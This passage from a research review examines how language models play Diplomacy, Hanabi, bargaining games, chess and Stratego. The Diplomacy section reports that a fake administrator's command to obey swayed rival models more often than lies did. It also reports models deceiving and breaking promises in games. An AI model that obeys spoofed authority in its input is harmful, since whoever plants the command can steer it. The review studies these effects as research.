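The ratings came from only 160 games, so the improvement probably reflects knowledge the model already had but didn't use. With supplied deductions, the small model, Qwen3-4B, beat GPT-4.1, the best model without a reasoning mode, by 4.2 points. That comparison is rough because Qwen3-4B played only five shuffles for each number of players, and the other models played different ones.

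The training also helped in a different cooperative game. Ten copies of the model each choose a whole number, and they win if the sum matches a hidden target within 50 rounds. The players don't know how many others there are or what they chose, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. The untrained model won 61 percent of 200 games and the trained model 73 percent. A repeat gave almost the same result (60.5 and 71.5 percent), so the difference is probably not due to chance.

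It's less clear that the model got better at understanding its partners. Suppose ten players have a current sum of 450 and a target of 500. If each adds 50, the sum becomes 950, but if each adds 5, they hit the target. A model that had only learned to make smaller changes would win more often without thinking about the others. The trained model also got better at answering questions about very long texts, which doesn't require cooperation. Its score on the longest texts rose from 37.2 to 43.6 percent. Its success rate on a mathematics test, with ten attempts per problem, stayed at 73.3 percent.

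*MARSHAL* (Yuan, 2026) reports that self-play training in strategic games also improved teams of agents on reasoning tests, including one in mathematics. An experimenter could test whether cooperation is what transfers by training the same small model on rated moves from a single-player game and then having it play the guessing game. If it improved as much as it did after training on Hanabi, the gain from Hanabi would have little to do with working with partners.

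## Negotiating and keeping agreements in Diplomacy and bargaining games

Hanabi players share a score, so a partner's hint may be confusing but won't be a lie. But in Diplomacy and bargaining games, a partner who offers help may gain more by betraying the player who accepts it. Players have to judge which offers to believe, which promises to make and how long to keep them.

### A turn of Diplomacy

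The Diplomacy board has 34 supply centres. Each one lets its owner keep one unit in play, and a power wins by holding 18 of them. A game year has two movement turns, in spring and autumn, and centres change hands after the autumn turn.

Players begin each turn by sending messages, privately to one rival or openly to everyone. They propose truces, trade information and plan joint attacks. They then write their orders in secret, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

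Suppose France has an army in Picardy and wants to take Belgium, which a single English fleet holds. The attack needs support from one more unit, and Germany privately promises to provide it with an army in the Ruhr. When Germany writes its orders, it has at least three options. It can give the support, and France takes Belgium by 2 to 1. It can leave the army where it is, and the attack fails. Or it can move the army into Burgundy, next to Paris, while the French army is busy in the north. France learns what Germany chose only when everyone reveals their orders.

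Whether a player gains more by keeping an agreement depends partly on how much of the game is left. Suppose an alliance gains each partner half a centre per year, while a surprise attack would gain two centres at once but end the alliance. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the attack gains more when fewer than four years remain. Whether a player kept its promises is therefore not enough to judge how well it played.

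Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate planning system. The planning system predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit those plans. The language model had only 2.7 billion parameters and learned from records of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* cites a 2024 reassessment by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero won mainly through strategy rather than communication. The agents in newer tests have no separate planner, so one general-purpose model must both negotiate and choose moves.

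### SPIN-Bench's games with and without messages

Yao and colleagues first tested whether models could play Diplomacy at all, using games without messages against six passive powers. Playing as France, o1-preview won in 7 years of game time, a human player in 8, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16. The other seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, had not won after 20 years.

In the main experiment's four-agent games, the tested model played Russia. GPT-4 Turbo controlled Austria and England, Claude 3.5 Haiku controlled France and Germany, and GPT-4o controlled Italy and Turkey. The table shows results from games without messages before the slash and from games with messages after it. The last column comes from a separate game among all six models.

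| Model playing Russia | Supply centres at the end | Attacks that succeeded | Peaceful messages per hostile message |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 / 10 | 44% / 83% | 9.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15 / 17 | 33% / 37% | 3.16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 / 8 | 14% / 36% | 2.76 |
| o1-preview | 15 / 11 | 69% / 67% | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 / 16 | 47% / 47% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 / 5 | 23% / 20% | 0.83 |

When the models could exchange messages, o1 ended with seven fewer centres and o1-preview with four fewer, while the other models held steady or gained. Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction can disrupt the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well.

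### Did o1 think worse or fight less?

The success rates of o1's orders do not suggest confused reasoning. A confused player should give more orders that fail, but o1's attacks succeeded almost twice as often with messages as without. In every setting, including those with two, three and five agents, o1's moves, attacks and supports for its own attacks succeeded at least as often with messages.

The number of attacks, however, fell sharply in most settings:

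| Agents | Powers o1 controlled | Centres at the start | Centres at the end, without / with messages | Successful attacks, without messages | Successful attacks, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 10 | 27 / 15 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 16 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 7 | 20 / 10 | 13 of 23 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | Russia | 4 | 17 / 10 | 28 of 64 | 10 of 12 |
| 5 | Germany | 3 | 15 / 4 | 21 of 34 | 9 of 12 |

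o1 made fewer attacks partly because a power with fewer centres has fewer units and gives fewer orders of every kind. But attacks also fell as a share of its moves, from 40 to 16 percent with four agents and from 33 to 10 percent with three. In those games, o1 seems to have made peace with neighbours whose territory it would otherwise have taken.

Yao and colleagues similarly think DeepSeek-R1 kept its 16 centres because it tended to provoke conflict and propose one-sided deals. If hostility protected DeepSeek-R1, o1's peacefulness could explain its losses even with its reasoning intact.

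The two-agent games fit this explanation less well. o1 made 12 successful attacks both with and without messages, but finished with 12 fewer centres when it could exchange them. An "attack" here means a move into a space that a rival's unit occupies, so a truce could still have kept o1 from taking empty centres. o1-preview also fits poorly, because it lost four centres while GPT-4o gained two, even though o1-preview's messages were less peaceful.

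A high success rate is also weak evidence of good reasoning. A player that attacks only when it is certain to win will rarely fail, but it will miss good chances to attack weak neighbours, which can be a planning mistake. So although the order counts are evidence against the idea that messages made o1 write garbled or illegal plans, they can't show that its strategy was sound.

Messages may also have helped o1's rivals ally against it. Without messages, o1 did very well in all four settings, so it was an obvious target. Such alliances could explain some of its losses with three or more agents, but not the two-agent result, because GPT-4o already controlled all of o1's rivals there.

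Each of these results seems to come from a single game. The fall in o1's centres is probably not just luck, since it happened in all four settings, but the smaller changes for other models mean very little. GPT-4o's rise from 15 to 17 centres is especially hard to interpret because another copy of GPT-4o controlled neighbouring Turkey.

Two tests would make the causes easier to separate. If o1 still did worse when its rivals could exchange messages but o1 could not, their cooperation would be a likely cause. If it did worse after reading irrelevant text as long as the messages, distraction would be more likely.

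### More agents or fewer powers?

Yao and colleagues also report that models do worse as the number of agents grows. But the tested model controlled three powers in the two-agent games and only one in the four- and five-agent games, so it started with 10, 7, 4 or 3 centres, depending on the setting.

As agents were added, o1's gains over its starting position in games without messages fell from 17 centres to 13, 13 and 12. Its final totals fell much more steeply, from 27 to 20, 17 and 15, because it also started with fewer centres each time. With messages, GPT-4o's gains rose from 8 centres to 11 and 13, then fell to 3 when the fifth agent joined. In that game, the tested model also played Germany instead of Russia, with o1-preview next door in France. A fair test of the effect of adding agents would keep the tested model's power and starting centres fixed.

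### What the message ratings measure

For the last column of the first table, Yao and colleagues had a language model rate 1,864 messages from games among six models. They name Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the rater in one place and o1 in another. If o1 was the rater, it rated some of its own messages.

All six models scored above 98 percent for sending messages that matched their stated strategy. Human raters agreed with nearly all of the labels behind these scores, which a model had assigned, but a rater who always answered "yes" would have agreed almost as often. The agreement is more informative for the other ratings, where the labels varied more.

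The rivals accepted 67 percent of o1's proposals but only 37 percent of GPT-4o's. Yao and colleagues treat acceptance as a sign of persuasiveness, but it also depends on what a player asks for. A rival risks much less by agreeing to a truce than by agreeing to send an army to help. Since o1 mostly proposed peace, its acceptance rate may be high because its requests were easy to accept.

DeepSeek-R1 made conditional offers ("if you move there, I will support you") most often, in 51 percent of cases, while GPT-4 Turbo did so in 3 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku acknowledged the other side's point of view most often, in 47 percent of its messages, but finished the four-agent game with only five centres, so showing an understanding of a rival evidently does not guarantee good moves.

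### A larger test, with the same puzzle

Duffy and colleagues, who developed the *Democratizing Diplomacy* harness, ran many more games. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Every turn had three rounds of messages, and the games ended by the game year 1925. The harness gives a player its goals, its relationship with each rival on a five-point scale from enemy to ally, a private diary and a list of legal moves.

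The score is

years survived + supply centres + years left on the clock if the model wins.

A model that reaches 1925 with 12 centres scores 37, which is 25 for the years since 1900 plus 12 for the centres. o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6. Llama 3.3 70B, which came last in SPIN-Bench's overall ranking, scored 38.1. The margins of error for these three are between 2.5 and 3.7 points, so the test doesn't clearly separate them.

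If o3's margin of 3.1 points is a 95 percent confidence interval, its score typically varied by about 7 points from one game to the next. Some of that variation comes from the bonus for an early win, but it is still a good reason to doubt any comparison between two individual games.

o3 stayed on good terms with its rivals even as its army grew, whereas rivals liked Kimi K2 much less. To find out whether good relationships were holding o3 back, Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages. o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They take this as a sign that o3 hesitated to attack its friends, which resembles what may have happened to o1.

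The evidence is weaker than it looks. The lead of 3.1 points is statistically significant and the lead of 0.65 is not, but this doesn't show that the two leads differ significantly. They differ by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 estimated from the reported p-values, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How much the prompt changes

Many models, especially small ones, ordered more than half of their units to hold their positions. Duffy and colleagues tried three increasingly aggressive prompts. In the first, they told the model to support its own attacks first. In the second, they described nearly every hold as a wasted turn, and in the third, they told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9 percent to 45.8, 40.8 and 24.1 percent. With the third prompt, Devstral-Small won nine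 of ten games as France, up from three of ten before.

Such a large improvement suggests that the small models already had the skills to win more often and only needed to be told to attack. However, a prompt that works against six weak opponents could fail badly against strong ones that exploit an undefended border.

Duffy and colleagues tested prompt changes with what they call critical state analysis. They saved one important moment of a game and replayed that turn 30 to 120 times with different prompts, which took about an eightieth of the text that full games would. Models gave more valid orders when the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list, included examples of support orders and left out the orders from earlier turns. Leaving out the earlier orders helped because models tended to copy them.

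They also used the method to study persuasion. In a position set in 1920, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiations to change that. Three models each played Turkey 20 times with each of six persuasion techniques, and Mistral Small played all the rivals. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy almost never worked. Lies and apologies worked better. A fake administrator's command to obey succeeded 31 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for lies.

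Success here meant that a rival stopped listing Turkey as an enemy. Changing a label doesn't commit a player to anything, so the result doesn't show that the rival would have stopped attacking. Replaying a single turn also can't show whether a lie helps the liar overall, because the harm from being caught comes later.

### Why models break their promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made while each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another decided whether the model kept each one in its next set of orders.

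| Promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To give support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Each of the four models broke 60 to 78 percent of its promises to give support or join an attack, but kept most of its promises to leave others alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit their strategy and broke the most limiting ones.

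Forgetting would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a unit has six legal orders, of which one gives the promised support and one attacks the ally. A player that had forgotten every promise and chose orders at random would break 83 percent of its promises of support but only 17 percent of its promises not to attack. A passive model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires one particular order.

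The harness also makes promises of support harder to keep. According to its prompts, the player will not see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so it has to carry the important points over in a summary. However, the template for later prompts has a place for the turn's messages, so it is unclear how much information the player loses. The list of possible orders includes supports for the player's own units but not for anyone else's, so a player that wants to support an ally's unit has to work out the order itself and write it in the correct notation.

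The judging method may inflate the count of broken promises. The second judge decides from the promiser's own actions, so it could record a broken promise when France offered to support a move that its ally never made. Three GPT-4o judges with different amounts of randomness agreed on 84 percent of 50 messages, which measures GPT-4o's consistency but not whether a person would agree with it.

Some betrayals were clearly deliberate attacks. In one game, Kimi K2 played France and threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but Kimi invaded about a year and a half later. Kimi wrote in its private diary that its army in Tuscany could threaten Italy and that moving on to Rome would disrupt Italy's defence. The table would not count this invasion as breaking the original agreement, because the judge looked only at the orders immediately after a promise. The broken-promise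 rates therefore probably include many failures to help but miss some of the most calculated betrayals.

In another game, Kimi K2 kept an agreement when it should have fought. Playing Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia kept advancing and eliminated Turkey within two years. While surrendering, Kimi passed on intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues infer that Kimi bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. Two games can't establish that, because Kimi's power and position also differed between them.

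The harness already collects the data researchers would need to tell whether a player broke a promise deliberately or forgot it. Before each set of orders, it prompts the player to list the moves it has agreed to and state whether it intends to make them. A player that lists a promise and plans to break it is acting strategically. A player that omits the promise has lost track of it, and one that plans to keep it but writes the wrong order has made a planning or notation error.

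### Deals between people and newer models

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two of the map's four regions. Players see only the areas around their own territory. On each turn, a player can hold one private negotiation of up to eight messages and can send troops to reinforce someone else's territory. Agreements are not binding.

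Forty university students and staff played 82 games, each against three language models, and won 41.5 percent. A mixed group of models won 22.0 percent from the same starting positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent, about the same as the people. These games are better evidence about current models than the Diplomacy results, which used models from 2025 or earlier, but the human players were not experts.

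| | People | Mixed group of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted deals without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder than the models. They almost never promised to send troops, and they walked away from more negotiations. The models broke a third of their agreements, and people broke a slightly larger share.

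Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most agreements but also deceived more often than the mixed group. O'Neill and colleagues measured deception using the models' private reasoning, which they didn't have for people. Counting broken agreements is a poor way to measure deception because a player can mislead a partner without breaking one, for example by hiding that they both want the same region. A player can also break an agreement it meant to keep.

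O'Neill and colleagues also changed how models negotiated, using 162 starting positions. When they barred a model from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 percent. Its rivals could still make deals with one another, whereas in SPIN-Bench, where messages hurt o1, either everyone could talk or nobody could. The two results don't conflict, because being left out while others negotiate is a clear disadvantage even for a player that might do better if nobody negotiated.

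Telling the models to demand better terms or to seek more support raised their win rate to 30.9 percent, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent. If each figure comes from 162 independent games, each gain has a standard error of about 5 points, so any single gain could be partly luck. Together, the gains suggest that the models tended to be too accommodating. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it give away more than a good competitor would.

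### Human tactics in Diplomacy messages

Bargaining well also depends on how a player phrases its messages. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics. These include discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, complimenting the other player and reassuring them.

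Players who used any of the tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the highest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, and even the highest accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in gains. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

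Much of the relationship may reflect how much players wrote. The use of every tactic correlated with the number of sentences at 0.83 or higher. Players who are doing well also have more units to coordinate and more rivals who want to talk to them, so success could lead to more negotiation as well as result from it. Li and colleagues found that eventual winners used more tactics than losers even when they held the same number of centres. This makes a player's current strength a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in experience or effort.

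Three small models then replied to the last message in each of 1,000 human negotiations. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, was closest to the human players in how often it used each tactic per sentence. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from them, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did.

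Additional training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought the models closer to the human pattern. None of the models played a full game, so it's unknown whether sounding more human would have helped them win. Advice that works between people may work differently on a language model, as the fake administrator's command did on Mistral Small.

### Bidding and bluffing in Cattle Trade

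In some bargaining games, players make offers without exchanging any messages. Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, tested models on one such game, the German card game Kuhhandel, sold in English as You're Bluffing! Four players collect sets of four matching animals, which range in value from 10 points for chickens to 1,000 for horses. The final score is

total value of completed sets × number of completed sets.

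A player with the horses and cows has 1,800 × 2 = 3,600 points. Adding the chickens, the lowest-value set in the game, raises the score to 1,810 × 3 = 5,430. A player therefore has to value a card by what it adds to the collection rather than by its printed number.

Players get animal cards through auctions and trades. In an auction, the player who draws a card either sells it to the highest bidder or keeps it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid. In a trade, one player makes a face-down offer for a rival's animal. The rival can accept without looking or make a face-down counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players swap their money, and the one who offered more wins the other's card. Some money cards are worth nothing, so a player can bluff with a stack of them.

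How often a bluff pays depends on how often rivals accept. If each player's card is worth V, rivals accept with probability q and otherwise counter with c coins, then an empty offer gains on average

q × V − (1 − q) × (V − c).

With a card worth 100 and a counteroffer of 10, the bluff is profitable only if rivals accept more than 47 percent of the time. Six of the seven language models accepted less often than that, so bluffing at random would usually lose. But a bluff against a player with no money is safe, since that player can't outbid it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, bluffed against such players and made large offers to rich rivals for valuable animals.

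An early version of *Cattle Trade*, covering 33 games among six models, found that models did better if they made high offers and often bought back the cards they were auctioning, while pure bluffing did poorly. The bluffing result looks less general in the full study, which has 242 games with seven inexpensive models and three simple programs. One of the programs, TrackerAgent, made empty offers in 27 percent of its trades and still outranked six of the seven models. Gemini 3 Flash, the only model above it, made them in 9 percent.

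Müller and Müller conclude that spending efficiently matters more than spending a lot. But they define efficiency as the final score divided by the coins spent, so a higher score raises a player's efficiency by definition. The individual mistakes are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which came last, spent almost as aggressively early in the game as at the end, and once started a trade when it had no money cards. DeepSeek V3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody bid against it.

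TrackerAgent avoids such mistakes with a few fixed rules. It records every card and payment the players have revealed, estimates how much money each rival has left, and bids slightly more than that. The models received the same public information in their prompts but didn't use it as well. They ran at low reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, so stronger models allowed to reason for longer might track this information better.

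## What restores performance

In *Cattle Trade*, a simple program that kept a record of everyone's cards and money outranked six of seven language models. An experimenter could test whether poor record-keeping held the models back by giving them the program's records and having them play again. If their scores rose to the program's level, record-keeping would probably have been a bottleneck. Researchers have tried many remedies of this kind, mostly to improve play, but the results also help test explanations of bad play.

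A remedy that improves play doesn't necessarily show what the model lacked, because it may bypass a skill whether or not the model had it. A beginner who copies a chess engine's moves will win, but that doesn't show whether the beginner's weakness was reading the board, looking ahead or judging positions, because the engine does all three. A remedy may also change several things at once. And it can seem to fail even though it supplies something the model needs. Suppose a good move requires both reading the board correctly and choosing well, and a model manages each 20 percent of the time. If the two are independent, it finds a good move 4 percent of the time. Perfect board reading would raise that only to 20 percent, so the model would still lose almost every game.

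### Leaving the search to a planner

A language model that writes a plan has to judge which actions bring the goal closer and carry out every step without a mistake. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) splits these jobs. The model wrote a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal, and a conventional planner used it to search for a plan. The planner repeatedly takes the state with the lowest estimate, works out every state one action away and adds those to its list of states to explore. Any plan it returns is valid, however bad the estimates are, because the planner applies the rules itself.

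For each domain, the model received the PDDL description, two example tasks, and sample heuristics for two other domains. It then wrote 25 heuristics in Python. The planner tried them all on 99 training tasks, kept the best one and used it on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger.

For each misplaced block, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it. In the earlier example, where C is on A and the goal is to have A on B, the estimate for A is 3. Putting C on the table lowers it to 1, while stacking B on C raises it to 5, so the search continues from the move that clears A.

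The table shows how many of the 90 tasks in each domain the planner solved with no heuristic, with a widely used general one, and with R1's.

| Domain | None | General | R1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
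| Total of 720 | 120 | 243 | 373 |

R1's heuristics, running in a slow planner written for teaching, solved more tasks than the 324 that the best traditional heuristic solved in a fast professional planner. Generating all 200 of R1's heuristics cost about $6.

R1's heuristic solved 60 more tasks than blind search in Blocksworld, but only 6 more in Sokoban. R1 can evidently produce a useful measure of progress in Blocksworld, which supports the view that models fail on long plans there mainly because they make mistakes in carrying them out. The planner carries out the steps in Sokoban too, so such mistakes can't explain the remaining difficulty, which is probably in recognising positions from which no plan can succeed. But the general heuristic solved only one more Sokoban task than R1's, so the result doesn't show a weakness specific to language models.

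R1 can handle dead ends when the rule is simple. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor collecting the spanners it needs to tighten some nuts, and can't go back for one it misses. R1's heuristic adds a large penalty whenever a nut has no spanner left for it, and solved more than twice as many tasks as the general heuristic.

These gains are over other heuristics, not over plans that R1 wrote itself, so they don't show how much the planner helped R1. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar method for planning with numerical quantities. Its model-written heuristics matched the best conventional planners in many cases.

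### Breaking a goal into smaller ones

A planner that lists every possible action can't work when there are infinitely many. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) tests models on 189 liquid-mixing problems, in which a model can pour any amount from one vessel into another. If three vessels each hold 10 litres of a different liquid and the goal is 5 litres in the proportions 40, 40 and 20 percent, the model has to calculate that it should pour 2, 2 and 1 litres.

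One remedy is a prompt based on means-ends analysis, an early AI method. Without help from an outside program, the model compares the current state with the goal, picks one difference and proposes an action to remove it. If the action needs something that is missing, such as an exact volume, finding it becomes a subgoal. Once the action is complete, the model writes out the contents of every vessel and repeats the process.

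| Problems solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 77.8% | 65.6% |
| Subgoals only | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| State tracking only | 91.0% | 75.1% |
| Both | 94.5% | 82.0% |

For Claude, subgoals alone added 12.7 points and state tracking alone added 13.2, but together they added only 16.7. Gains from fixing separate weaknesses should roughly add up, so much of the improvement may come from something the two share, such as making the model work more carefully. The full prompt led models to write roughly two to four times as much text, but more computing alone is a less likely explanation, because Claude solved only 86.8 percent of the problems when it had three attempts at each with the ordinary prompt.

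The prompt helped most on problems where the liquids had to pass through an intermediate vessel, which makes the equations harder. Claude's success rate on these problems rose from 33.3 to 87.4 percent, but Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 15.1 percent, presumably because it couldn't do the algebra. GPT-5.4 gained only 4.2 points overall, no more than from a rival prompt that imitates a search. Li and Kingsford turned off every model's thinking mode, so a model that reasons at length might already do much of this unprompted.

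### Writing a program that plays

A model can also write a program to carry out the steps instead of working through them itself. This worked for the Tower of Hanoi, where models could write programs for much larger puzzles than they could solve move by move.

Results from more complicated games are harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the top three open-source entries, as of the end of June, in a contest based on ARC-AGI-3's short, unfamiliar games. The winner, The Duck, uses a small Qwen model that stores the game state in Python variables and writes code to examine it before acting. The second- and third-place entries use a Gemma model that picks actions directly from images of the board.

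The Duck's win is weak evidence that writing code helped, because its base model was also different. Tufa Labs, which built it, attributes the gains to image input and better base models, and found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse. The third-placed entry also scored best when its extra machinery for comparing candidate actions was switched off.

In StarCraft, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. The game runs at 24 frames per second, so a language model that takes several seconds to answer would be far too slow to choose every action itself. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) instead gave each model one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the game. The model started with a bot that only gathered minerals. It could compile its code, play practice games against other bots and read the records of those games.

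GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots of any model, but they won only 7 percent of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest bots written by people. A finished bot reads the position directly from the game, so it can't lose track as a language model might. Its losses must come from poor strategy or poor code, and the one-hour limit probably contributed to both.

The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began to play them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. This fits the evidence from *Earthborne Rangers* that models did worse because they explored too little, but models that program better may also seek out strong opponents sooner. Claude Fable 5.1 did about as well as Gemini 4 Argon, although it practised almost entirely against weaker bots. Assigning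 the practice opponents could show whether playing stronger ones raises scores.

### A chess engine's network inside a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues built the Princeton model Queen to test whether a language model plays chess badly because it can't make sense of the position. They connected a small language model to the neural network of Leela, a chess engine. Leela's network turns the position into lists of numbers that reflect where the pieces are, which moves are legal and what tactics are available. Extra layers let the language model use those numbers while it writes.

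The researchers first trained the extra layers on questions whose answers a program could verify, such as which pieces stand on a given file, or which could give check after a certain series of moves. They then trained the model on about 8,400 explanations of good moves written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rating was 1,782 at this stage and reached 2,697 after seven more rounds of training, about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

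Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela's network only from the early version, so the fair comparison is with 1,782, not 2,697.

| Early version of Queen | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| With the network, but without the question training | 514 | 1.3% |

A rating of 514 only means that the model lost all 32 of its games, so its true strength could be far lower. The version without Leela's network still received a full list of the pieces and their squares, and the same question training. It lacked only what Leela works out from the position, such as threats and the value of a move. The last row shows that Leela's analysis doesn't help a language model that hasn't learned to interpret it.

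Leela's network plays at close to superhuman strength by itself, so Queen might just copy its moves. To check, Bhaskar and colleagues took 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, and found that Queen and Leela chose different moves in 53.8 percent of them. This is weak evidence that Queen chooses independently, because a model that copied Leela with small random errors would also disagree often when the best moves are nearly tied. Queen matched Leela 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random choice among five moves.

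A text-only model can learn to play much better than a rating of 514. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on complete games and estimated its rating at 1,788 from matches against Stockfish, though the two ratings are on different scales. Supplying the position separately may still make training easier. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, argue that a chess model trained only on lists of moves must learn both to reconstruct the board and to choose good moves, and that these skills make conflicting demands on its training data.

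Leela's network was present throughout the seven later rounds of training, so these rounds test a different cause. In each round, Queen suggested three moves for a position and analysed the position that followed each move. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Queen then trained on this explanation if Stockfish rated the explanation's line of play no worse than Queen's earlier one. Queen thus learned to find immediately what it had previously found only by looking a move further ahead.

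The 915-point gain suggests that looking ahead was a second bottleneck. But Stockfish also supplied a good move whenever all three suggestions were bad, so some of the improvement came from Stockfish's stronger play. Better moves didn't bring equally good explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and gave its own 3.61.

### Guessing the hidden pieces in Stratego

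In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns an enemy piece's rank only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Ataraxos, a specialised system with no language model, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ataraxos works. One network learned to choose moves by playing 163 million games against itself. Another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws likely arrangements of those pieces from the second network and uses the first to play out each candidate move for those arrangements. It then shifts its choice towards the moves that led to the best positions.

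| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search with naive guesses about hidden pieces | 2,148 |
| Search with learned guesses | 2,218 |
| The same, but free to stray from the trained network's choices | 1,733 |

Search with learned guesses adds 123 points, enough to score about 67 percent against the version without search. Most of the strength seems to come from the trained network. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side, the network won all three of its 50-game series against top players without searching. The last row shows that search can also make play worse. The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and without a penalty for straying from the trained network, it picks moves that work only against such an opponent.

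The same methods scored an average of 24.4 to 24.9 points in Hanabi with two to five players, when every player was a copy of the same agent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent learned from the results of its own games and beat the two strongest human players by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. A network with enough practice can therefore play well despite hidden information. We can't tell from these systems what a language model lacks, but they make lack of practice a plausible explanation for its worse play in harder games.

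### Training a language model to play Diplomacy

A Diplomacy player with ten units, each with about 26 possible orders, has about 26¹⁰ (140 trillion) combinations to choose from. DipLLM, by Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), has a language model choose one order at a time, so it makes ten choices among about 26 options each. Each request includes the orders already chosen, so the model can still coordinate its units.

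The language model was also trained on games that DipNet, an older Diplomacy program, played without messages. A search procedure rated DipNet's possible orders, and the model learned to favour the highly rated ones. The test compares four versions of the model, each playing one power against six copies of DipNet. A player's score is the square of its supply centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts, so seven equal players average 14.3 percent.

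| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| All orders at once | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Training added only 0.6 percentage points when the model had to choose all its orders at once, but 19.5 when it chose them one at a time. Training would therefore have looked nearly useless if it had been tried alone. Even without training, the model rose from 0.2 to 9.9 percent when it chose one order at a time. Its knowledge of the game stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the number of possible combinations of orders was limiting its play. But the model also received a separate request for each unit, so the extra computation may have helped.

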